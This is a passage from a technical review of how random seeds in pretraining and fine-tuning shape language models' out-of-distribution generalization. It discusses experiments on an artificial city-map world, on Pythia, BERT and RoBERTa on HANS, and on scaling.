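Before fine-tuning, models A and B give the same output for every input. But during fine-tuning, each product vw changes at a rate proportional to v² + w², which is 4.25 for the weights 2 and 0.5 but 2 for the weights 1 and 1. Most of the change therefore occurs in the first feature for model A and in the second for model B.

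In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze a closely related network with many features. They prove that the relative size of the starting weights in its two layers doesn't affect which function pretraining finds, but does affect the hidden representation and therefore the result of fine-tuning. Developers choose this setting, so it isn't a seed effect, but it shows that differences in pretraining can affect later generalization without changing the pretraining loss.

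Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found the same thing in trained language models. They generated text from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then trained simple classifiers on each model's representation to identify hidden parts of a sentence's structure.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
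| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make later tasks harder | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table had a perfect loss and the worst results on both tasks, so predicting text well doesn't guarantee a useful representation. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and accuracy kept rising after the loss stopped falling.

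Liu and colleagues attribute these differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change. The ordinary model's total curvature was less than half that of the deliberately impaired one. They also prove that, under some conditions, the noise in gradient descent keeps moving a model toward flatter solutions after it reaches the minimum loss. But they tested mostly on data like the training data, and they compared training methods and model sizes instead of seeds.

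More recent work has found similar mismatches in larger models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on an unusually large amount of text with several levels of weight decay. The default level of 0.1 gave the lowest loss, but 0.3 gave the best average results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) gave another model of that size extra pretraining with an optimizer that seeks flat solutions. It scored slightly worse than a conventionally trained version (42.9 against 43.2 on a set of benchmarks), but then lost 31% less performance when fine-tuned on mathematics.

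*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) adopts the more common view that models with equal pretraining loss perform equally well on later tasks. That may be a good approximation when models differ a lot in loss, but it is less helpful for comparing seeds, because their losses barely differ.

### A map the model never sees

Yang and Park varied only the pretraining seed. They used an artificial world that Park (2026) had introduced in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. It consists of 5,175 cities on a flat map, each named by an arbitrary number. The pretraining text states geometric relations between cities. Park's seven tasks covered distances, angles, areas, perimeters, compass directions, whether two lines cross, and whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others. Yang and Park used seven geometric tasks of this kind.

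The text never gives these cities' coordinates, so a six-layer transformer can only learn their positions from the relations. Researchers know the true map and can compare it with the model's activations after the fifth layer.

The fine-tuning task, which is new to the model, is to give the signed angle between two lines, each running from one city to another. In every training example, all four cities are in the Americas or all four are in the rest of the world. The OOD test mixes the two groups. Pretraining statements also mixed them freely, so a model could have placed every city on one map, but a model that handles the two groups separately can fit the fine-tuning examples just as well.

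An answer is correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization, because models whose pretraining never related the two groups scored as high as 0.20.

### The results of 278 pretraining runs

Yang and Park pretrained 278 models, whose final losses all fell within a 5% band, and fine-tuned each one. Peak out-of-distribution accuracy during fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 models passed the 0.205 threshold, and 15 reached 0.30, although median accuracy on held-out examples from within the groups was 0.89. Most seeds therefore led to the same failure to generalize out of distribution, which a few models partly avoided.

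Models with lower pretraining loss tended to have somewhat better OOD accuracy (correlation −0.41), but loss was a poor guide to the best models. The 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the top 15. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss. OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the final checkpoints, so the ranking was largely settled by the time the runs reached that loss.

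To compare the two stages, they took seven pretrained models from across the range and fine-tuned each with fourteen seeds:

| Pretrained model | Lowest OOD accuracy | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top group | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Good | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Borderline | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Borderline | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Borderline | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Poor | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
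| Poor | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this grid, but the earlier figure of 73.6%, from randomly chosen models, is a better estimate of its usual share. The models in this grid were chosen from across the range, which exaggerates the differences between them. The fine-tuning seed made a large difference only to the borderline models. Similarly, noise in the two-feature model rarely changed which feature was preferred unless pretraining had left a weak preference.

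To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds and trained a model for each of the 90 new combinations of one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original score barely correlated with how its starting weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or with how its data order did with other starting weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, although its two source seeds had scored 0.30 and 0.25. The evidence is fairly noisy because each combination was run only once, but it suggests that no set of starting weights is good independently of the data order.

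### Similar representations that adapt differently

In Park's earlier results, models trained on a single task had quite different representations, even when only the seed differed. Training on two or three tasks raised the average similarity between models to about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for models with no task in common, and reduced the variation between seeds. These results might suggest that the seed would have little effect after pretraining on seven tasks.

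But Park also found that a well-organized representation doesn't always change in an organized way. A model pretrained on all seven tasks was fine-tuned on examples about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the examples concerned angles, the model could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when they concerned distances, it could use them only for distances. A readout fitted to the old cities located the new ones with nearly ten times as much error when fine-tuning had included distances as when it hadn't. Including the new cities in pretraining removed the problem.

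Seeds can therefore be very similar on average and still differ greatly after fine-tuning. Park also found that a model's map hardly changes after about the first 15% of pretraining, which fits Yang and Park's finding that the ranking of seeds is settled before pretraining ends.

### Supplying the correct map

Correlations can't establish that the representation causes the difference, so Yang and Park changed the representation directly. In one experiment, they added a vector computed from each city's true coordinates to the model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Average out-of-distribution accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

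The added vectors also give the model a label for each city, which might have helped regardless of geometry. To check this, Yang and Park shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent vector for the wrong place. OOD accuracy stayed at 0.17, while accuracy within the groups was still 0.87, so the benefit came from the correct geometry. The experiment also rules out the possibility that the fine-tuning examples were too limited to teach the general rule.

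These models used a separate implementation with eight pretraining tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the 278 runs. They also took the coordinates from the added vectors instead of computing them, and without the vectors their accuracy fell to chance or below.

### Copying a good run's representation

An ideal map is sufficient for generalization, but ordinary runs might still differ for other reasons. Yang and Park therefore tried to copy the representation of one of the best runs, the teacher, into two poor ones. They first continued each poor run's pretraining with an added loss,

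L = ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the model's activation after the fifth layer on text x. This pulls the poor run's representation toward the teacher's. They then fine-tuned the model with the added loss still in place. For comparison, they trained the same poor runs to copy the teacher's output probabilities.

| Treatment | OOD accuracy, first poor run | OOD accuracy, second poor run |
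| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copying its outputs with five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copying its representation before fine-tuning only | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copying it before fine-tuning, then limiting further change | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Copying it before and during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the teacher's outputs made the models' predictions more like the teacher's but didn't improve generalization, so the teacher's advantage doesn't seem to come from how it predicts pretraining text. Extra pretraining without copying didn't help either (0.10 in the one run tested).

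However, only the last treatment passes the 0.205 threshold. Starting fine-tuning from a copy of the teacher's representation was not enough, so some of the gain comes from the teacher's continued influence during fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that the representation matters, but weaker evidence that the starting representation alone determines the outcome. Even the full treatment left both models well below the best ordinary runs.

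Copying the representation also helped where fine-tuning had failed. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models passed the threshold, and neither did any of 25 runs with further training on statements relating the two groups. Copying the representation from a model whose pretraining text did relate the groups raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32, even though the fine-tuning examples still never mixed them.

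### Limiting change during fine-tuning

Poor runs still fit the fine-tuning examples, apparently by changing their poor representations. Runs whose weights changed more in total tended to have lower OOD accuracy (correlation −0.40), which resembles feature distortion. Yang and Park therefore fine-tuned all 278 models again, penalizing each model for moving away from its own recent fifth-layer activations.

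With this penalty, many poor runs could no longer learn the task even within the groups. In-distribution accuracy, previously high for most runs, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and predicted OOD accuracy better (correlation 0.67, up from 0.51). The penalty didn't repair poor representations, but it made them easier to detect with an in-distribution test.

A run can have a useful representation but lose its benefit when ordinary fine-tuning changes it, which makes it hard to rank runs as simply better or worse. Yang and Park copied the representations of 274 "teacher" runs, one at a time, into the same poor run. The poor run's gains correlated with how well each teacher generalized under the penalty (correlation 0.70). In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the gains did not correlate positively with how well the teachers did after ordinary fine-tuning (correlation −0.21).

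### Tests on Pythia

All these results come from tiny models of a world in which a single map can answer every question, which is not true of real text. Yang and Park therefore repeated the copying experiment with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, small language models trained on ordinary English text. They used the ten pretraining runs of each model that van der Wal and colleagues had assembled.

The fine-tuning text described 400 invented people, the cities they live in and the countries those cities belong to. For 240 of the people, it also included questions about which country they live in, with answers. The OOD test used the same kind of question for the other 160, so the model had to combine two facts it had seen only separately. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones (chance is 0.05). Each model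 had only one fine-tuning run in this comparison, so the ranges include some fine-tuning noise.

For the worst 160M model, copying a better run's representation near the top of the network raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that held the model to its own representation at the same layer gave 0.26. For two weak 410M models, which have 24 layers, copying at layers 20 and 22 raised accuracy from 0.28 and 0.37 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and clearly beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying at earlier layers added little, and did harm when weighted heavily. Copying the outputs again left accuracy close to ordinary fine-tuning's level.

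This is encouraging evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to the artificial world. We can infer less from it about how much the pretraining seed normally matters in language models. One of the two 410M teachers scored 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range, yet copying its representation raised both weak models to around 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes and unusual benchmark scores in two of the ten 410M runs, so ordinary monitoring might have detected some of the variation at that size.

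### Choosing a good run in advance

If pretraining settles so much, a developer would like to identify a good model before fine-tuning it, but standard probes may miss the differences that affect OOD accuracy. Of the ten measures Yang and Park tried, those that summarize the representation's geometry, such as how accurately a linear readout recovers the cities' coordinates, had almost no correlation with OOD accuracy (at most 0.16 in absolute value). Van der Wal and colleagues similarly found that the Pythia runs encode grammar, sentiment and topic about equally well across seeds.

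The best measure was how accurately a linear readout could extract the answer to the new task from the pretrained model's activations. The top tenth of models on this measure included 7 of the 15 best, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but most of the models in that tenth were not among the best. Yang and Park therefore showed that changing the representation changes generalization, but did not identify which property of the representation is responsible.

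A short fine-tuning trial better predicts which models will generalize. After fine-tuning with the penalty on representational change, a model that generalized had higher in-distribution accuracy than one that didn't in about 95% of pairs. This test requires no OOD examples, but it requires fine-tuning every candidate, and Yang and Park report it only for the artificial world.

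## Whether larger and better-pretrained models vary less

The models in Yang and Park's main experiments had only six layers. The seed ought to matter less in a larger model with more pretraining, because pretraining should already have made the useful features of a text easier for the model to use. Such models tend to score higher on diagnostic sets, but a higher average doesn't imply that runs agree more. Even if they do, they may all have learned the wrong rule.

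### Averages, spread and arbitrary choices

Suppose every fine-tuning run learns either the intended rule, which scores 100% on a diagnostic set, or a proxy, which scores 0%. If a run learns the intended rule with probability q, average accuracy is q, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(q(1 − q)), and two runs learn different rules with probability 2q(1 − q).

| Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Chance that two runs follow different rules |
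| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10 points | 2% |
| 10% | 30 points | 18% |
| 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| 90% | 30 points | 18% |
| 99% | 10 points | 2% |

As average accuracy rises, the spread across seeds first grows and then shrinks. A larger model can therefore vary more than a smaller one because the smaller one almost always learned the proxy. A spread of 10 points can occur when nearly every run succeeds or when nearly every run fails.

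Most real scores lie between 0% and 100%, but a ceiling can still hide the effect of the seed. Suppose the seed raises or lowers the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by up to 0.5. Accuracy then ranges from 38% to 62% for a model that averages around 50%, and from 92% to 97% for one that averages around 95%. The second range is only a fifth as wide, although the seed shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A narrower spread is therefore good evidence that a model's choice depends less on the seed only when the scores aren't close to 0% or 100%.

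### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

"Better pretrained" can mean more text, longer training or lower loss, and Yang and Park's results suggest that loss alone is a poor guide. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and tested three models for each amount. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

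They fine-tuned these models on 20 tasks in which two features predicted the label equally well. One was a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". The test sentences came from new templates, and in them the two features predicted different labels. A score of 1 meant that a model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 meant that it always followed the surface feature.

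A model might choose the surface feature only because it can't detect the linguistic one. To check for this, Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Most models learned nearly all the features, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic ones. But when both features were available, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature, so models needed much more pretraining to rely on linguistic features than to detect them.

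To measure how strong this preference was, the researchers replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones in which only the linguistic feature gave the right label:

| Words of pretraining text | Share of such examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | Not fully reached even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
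| About 30 billion | Already partly winning at 0% |

This is strong evidence that more pretraining can change which rule a model tends to learn. Clear counterexamples to the word-overlap rule make up about 0.03% of MNLI's training pairs, less than the smallest proportion tested here.

The study by Warstadt and colleagues is weaker evidence that more pretraining makes the choice between linguistic and surface features less arbitrary. With no counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic feature but still followed the surface one much of the time, so the model with the most pretraining was also the hardest to predict. Much of this variation came from differences between tasks. For instance, RoBERTa-base usually followed grammar rather than the presence of the word "the", but it did so less often when the surface feature was capitalization. The study also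 varied the learning rate and the pretrained model instead of the fine-tuning seed, so its results don't show how often a new seed would reverse the choice on a given task.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed a way to predict which feature a model will use. Their measure is how hard each feature is to extract from the pretrained model. They train a classifier to detect the feature and compute its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the model's representations. If the classifier becomes accurate after a few examples, few bits are needed. They then compare the proxy s with the target feature t:

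relative extractability of the target = MDL(s)/MDL(t)

A ratio above 1 means that the target is easier to extract than the proxy.

They first tested this on a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the target was whether it contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network learned the target perfectly once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the proxy. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the proxy.

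The main experiment used 20 pairs of target and proxy features in English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of contradicting examples that brought the fine-tuned model close to perfect performance. This share tended to fall as the target's relative extractability rose, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was easier to extract than the proxy, models often learned it with no contradicting examples. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), extends the finding to models trained by reward.

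Relative extractability plays much the same role as the pretrained difference d in the two-feature model. If one feature is far easier to extract, models should use it whatever the seed, and if the two are about equally easy, small random effects could determine which one a model uses. Lovering and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they used only three seeds per setting and studied differences between feature pairs. They also note that they had not shown that extractability causes models to use one feature over the other.

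If the prediction is right, more pretraining won't reduce seed variation on every task. It could make a difficult target as easy to extract as its proxy. Models that would all have relied on the proxy would then learn one or the other depending on the seed. Variation would fall only once the target became clearly easier to extract than the proxy.

### Model size and HANS

The HANS results in Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), *Generalization in NLI*, partly follow this pattern. They fine-tuned ten models on MNLI, most of them with several seeds and two versions of the training code. The table gives mean accuracy on all of HANS, plus or minus the standard deviation between runs. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

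| Model | Parameters | Standard code (3 runs each) | Custom code | Runs with custom code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.02 | 5 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 million | 51.0 ± 0.04 | 52.3 ± 0.3 | 10 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 50.4 ± 0.1 | 51.1 ± 0.3 | 5 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 51.0 ± 0.3 | 52.0 ± 0.4 | 5 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54.0 ± 0.8 | 69 ± 4 | 16 |
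| BERT-large | 340 million | 72.0 ± 2.0 | 77.8 ± 2.4 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 2.2 | 4 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 70.6 ± 2.9 | 70.5 ± 1.6 | 4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73.1 ± 1.1 | 77.7 ± 1.7 | 10 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80.0 ± 0.6 | 82.1 ± 1.0 | 3 |

The four smallest BERTs vary the least across seeds of any models in the table, and they also perform the worst. A model that always follows the heuristics scores 50% on HANS, and these models barely exceed that, although with the custom code their MNLI accuracy rises from 67% to 80%. Their scores vary little because every run relies on the same heuristics.

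Beyond that point, whether larger models vary less depends on the training code. BERT-large varied less than BERT-base with the custom code but more with the standard code. ALBERT's spread also fell with size under one version of the code and rose under the other. Only RoBERTa's spread fell with size under both. Parameter count also predicts accuracy poorly, since ALBERT-base scored 69% and BERT-mini, with about as many parameters, scored 52%.

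Most of these comparisons involve too few runs to be informative. With only three runs of BERT-large, chance could easily produce the apparent fall from 4 points to 2.4. The comparison between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base is better, because the models are similar in size and had 16 and 10 runs respectively. If scores are normally distributed, a fall from 4 points to 1.7 would have a p-value of roughly 0.01.

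A ceiling on the overall score doesn't explain this fall. If RoBERTa-base gets nearly all the entailed examples right, a total of 77.7% implies about 55% on the examples where the heuristics fail, which leaves plenty of room to vary in either direction. But the 55% might average constructions that nearly every run gets right with others that nearly every run gets wrong. The finding also may not generalize, because Diender's comparison of thirty RoBERTa runs with the hundred BERT runs suggested that RoBERTa was more sensitive to the seed.

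In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) studied only word overlap. They fine-tuned each model six times with different seeds and learning rates and reported the median. The table gives their results after six epochs, including those for ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot replaced words. The last two columns give accuracy on only the examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer.

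| Diagnostic set | Model | Ordinary test, base to large | Contrary cases, base | Contrary cases, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT | 84.5% to 85.8% | 43.5% | 68.0% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | RoBERTa | 87.1% to 89.3% | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| PAWS-QQP, reordered questions | RoBERTa | 91.6% to 91.9% | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| PAWS-QQP, reordered questions | ELECTRA | 91.8% to 92.5% | 35.1% | 42.0% |
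| ALSQA, unanswerable questions | ELECTRA | 83.5% to 91.0% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

The larger model did better on the contrary cases in every row, and on HANS the gain was much greater than on the ordinary test. This supports the claim about average accuracy, but the table reports only medians, so it doesn't show the spread. The two results for RoBERTa also show how much a conclusion about size can depend on the test. RoBERTa-large nearly solved the lexical-overlap cases in HANS but still got about three quarters of the contrary cases in PAWS-QQP wrong. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on word overlap by how much worse a model does on contrary cases than on cases that fit the heuristic. By this measure, RoBERTa-large relied on overlap slightly more on PAWS-QQP, with a gap of 70.9 points compared with 68.2 for RoBERTa-base.

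Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from pretraining. They sorted 3,000 unseen sentences by the probability a group of language models assigned them, then measured each model's perplexity (lower is better). RoBERTa-large's perplexity was only 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on probable sentences, but 33% lower on improbable ones. For BERT the figures were 4% and 15%. Larger models may therefore be better at learning from rare cases, such as the few MNLI pairs whose labels contradict the word-overlap heuristic. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test how well models learn from unusual fine-tuning examples.

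### Whether RoBERTa removes the barriers

Juneja and colleagues also repeated their study of loss barriers with RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. RoBERTa did much better on the lexical-overlap cases, and its fine-tuned copies did not form clear clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT's clusters may be a sign that the model would benefit from more pretraining.

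Barriers remained between the RoBERTa models, with convexity gaps about as large as those between BERT models, but the gaps no longer sorted the models into groups. More pretraining may have removed the sharp division between two kinds of solution without bringing the runs into a single basin. RoBERTa and BERT differ in more than the length of pretraining, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

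### When larger models split into two groups

The evidence so far is compatible with a gradual trend toward agreement between seeds. But seeds can also diverge as models grow, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers with hundreds of seeds at each of several sizes and looked at the whole distribution of scores.

In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote answers backwards and had markers to help them line up digits. With 200 seeds per size, the smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. The scores suddenly split into a high group and a low group at three layers or, when width was varied instead, at two attention heads per layer. As size increased further, more seeds scored in the high group.

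This split can make progress look more abrupt than it is. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score then rises steadily from 18% to 82%, but a developer who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump from low scores to high ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually.

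A counting task with 250 seeds per model size gave similar results. Accuracy jumped with size under seed 93 but rose almost in a straight line under seed 205. Neither seed is special, because the same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes. In some size ranges, average accuracy fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

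Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any part of the answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups. The scores therefore did not split merely because the test required an exactly correct answer.

### A larger model can choose either rule

The addition runs either generalized or failed. An experiment more relevant to which rule a model learns used McCoy, Frank and Linzen's task, in which a model turns statements into questions by moving either the main auxiliary (the correct rule) or the first one. The example questions fit both rules, but other sentences in the training data contained indirect hints about sentence structure. On test sentences where the two rules produce different questions, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other.

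When 90% of the hints favored the correct rule, most three-layer models scored around 70%. With six layers, most models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The smaller models thus had similar scores but applied neither rule consistently. The larger models each followed one rule consistently, and which one depended on the seed. If 85% of the larger models had learned the correct rule, their average accuracy would be 85%, higher than that of the smaller models, but with a standard deviation of 36 points.

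Better data made models more likely to learn the correct rule but did not guarantee it. When the share of hints favoring that rule reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, yet some seeds still scored 0%. Even when every hint favored the correct rule, a model could still fail to learn it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the data may have lacked diversity.

None of these models were pretrained. To study pretrained ones, Zhao and colleagues took two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer. They then trained 80 copies of each size on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not answer in the required format, and the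 other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. All 80 copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher.

The larger model was more reliable here, but it trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two, so size wasn't the only difference. The comparison is also limited because the test was similar to part of the training data, and because failing to produce a valid answer is much easier to notice than relying on the wrong rule.

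### Steady scores and unsteady answers

Van der Wal and colleagues assembled fifty pretraining runs, which allow a comparison of model sizes without fine-tuning. They judged pretraining to be largely stable, and the only two outliers were at 410 million parameters, the largest size. Even without those two, the 410-million-parameter runs passed through the stages of training at less consistent times than the smaller models. These results don't suggest that instability shrinks with size, though they aren't evidence that it keeps growing.

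Consistency is hard to interpret because runs can agree more when they are less accurate. Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between their runs peaked at about 0.7 out of 1 early in pretraining, then fell to its final level of about 0.5 as accuracy improved. They suspect that the early agreement came from models choosing the same wrong answers by default.

A similar gap between scores and answers appears in fine-tuning. The published version of *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* uses ten seeds to compare RoBERTa-large with Llama3.2-3B, a decoder with about nine times as many parameters. Llama's scores had a smaller spread on 10 of the 12 tasks. (The paper calls its measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations. On COPA, RoBERTa's figure of 16.8 is therefore a spread of nearly 17 points,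 where a true variance of that size would mean about 4.)

Llama's individual answers were not clearly more consistent across runs than RoBERTa's. Pairs of Llama runs agreed more often than pairs of RoBERTa runs on eight tasks, but less often on the other four. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the spread in accuracy was 1.6 points for Llama and 7.4 for RoBERTa, yet pairs of Llama runs agreed on only 81% of answers, compared with 87% for RoBERTa. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that BERT's answers depended on the seeds about as much at every size.

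Llama's smaller spread in scores may have little to do with its size. Fine-tuning trained a low-rank adapter with about 2.3 million parameters for Llama, but updated all of RoBERTa's weights. Some of RoBERTa's largest spreads were also on small datasets, where failed runs are a known problem. All the tests were in-distribution, so they don't show whether different runs of either model learned different rules.

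### Whether a single pass leaves the choice open

*Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, argues that the seed should still matter in large language models. It calls training path-dependent if details such as the seed change the result, and argues that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pretraining stops far from convergence, the point at which further training hardly improves the model.

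The evidence comes from older models. Loss barriers often separate fine-tuned copies of BERT, but copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for longer, appeared to have no such barriers between them. The post suggests that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses it. Because large language models usually pass through their data only once, the post infers that they must be far from convergence, like BERT, and therefore path-dependent. It also predicts that smaller models trained on more data should be more consistent than larger models with the same loss. The post presents this argument as tentative and says that experiments could test it.

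Several steps in the post's argument look doubtful. The post relies on Juneja and colleagues' appendix to show that fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa are connected, but the barriers there were about as large as BERT's. The number of passes through the pretraining text is also a poor measure of convergence. BERT's developers reported about forty passes, while a current model can be trained on hundreds of times more text in one pass. Kwok and colleagues found that barriers between fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B tended to grow with more pretraining, even after trillions of tokens.

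Some evidence points the other way. The post cites an experiment in which later RoBERTa checkpoints were more likely to produce connected copies, though each comparison used a single pair of models. Lovering and colleagues' results also fit the idea that one feature can become so easy to extract that fine-tuning reliably selects it.

The larger problem is that two connected models can still behave differently. The 88 BERT models in the larger MNLI cluster lay in roughly the same basin, but their scores on the lexical-overlap cases had a standard deviation of 11 points. Even if more pretraining did remove the barriers, a fine-tuned model's behavior on unusual inputs could depend on the path its training took. The post may well be right that seeds still matter, but the number of passes probably isn't the reason. It also points out that a path-independent process can produce poor models, as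 the smallest BERTs illustrate.

### Models with 7 billion parameters or more

The best test would be to fine-tune several large models many times each and compare how much each model's out-of-distribution scores vary between runs. Very few studies from 2026 do anything like this with models of 7 billion parameters or more, and most studies at this size use three runs per model. If a larger model's scores had half the standard deviation of a smaller one's, researchers would need about 18 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

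The clearest recent result comes from a speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues. The range of error rates on Common Voice fell from 8.57 points across six runs of the two-billion-parameter model to 2.66 across three runs of the eight-billion-parameter one. Part of this drop comes from the number of runs, since six runs usually cover a wider range than three. If error rates follow a bell curve, the ranges correspond to standard deviations of about 3.4 and 1.6 points. The larger model may therefore vary about half as much, but three runs are too few to establish that. Its spread on the unfamiliar Common Voice recordings was still more than 40 times its spread on familiar ones.

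Size is clearly no guarantee of consistency, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek fine-tunes differed by 7.7 points even with 36 billion parameters.

Other studies at this size repeat training but don't test out of distribution. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) ran some of its methods three times on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. For the baseline trained on random inputs, the standard deviations were 0.3 to 0.8 points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and slightly smaller for the larger model on all three. According to the paper, three runs are too few to establish statistical significance.

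*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for a competition. With a single seed, larger training sets seemed to reduce its errors on 1,000 test items from 49 to 35. With three new seeds, it averaged about 40 errors at every training-set size, so the apparent improvement was seed noise. The seed changed the outcome on only 6.2% of items, but that was enough to produce the false trend.

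The widest variation came from noisy training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a classification dataset and fine-tuned Llama-2, which has at least 7 billion parameters, with three additional seeds. One run lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and the third collapsed completely.

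## Generalization that arrives late in a run

Most of the experiments so far compared models after a fixed amount of training. But the rule a network follows can change during training, sometimes long after its ordinary scores have stopped improving. If two runs disagree when training stops, they may have settled on different rules, or one may be further along toward the same rule.

When a model starts to generalize only late in a run, researchers call it delayed generalization, or grokking if the change is abrupt. In the best-understood case, a network first memorizes its training examples and only later learns to calculate the answers.

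### How a general solution replaces a memorized one

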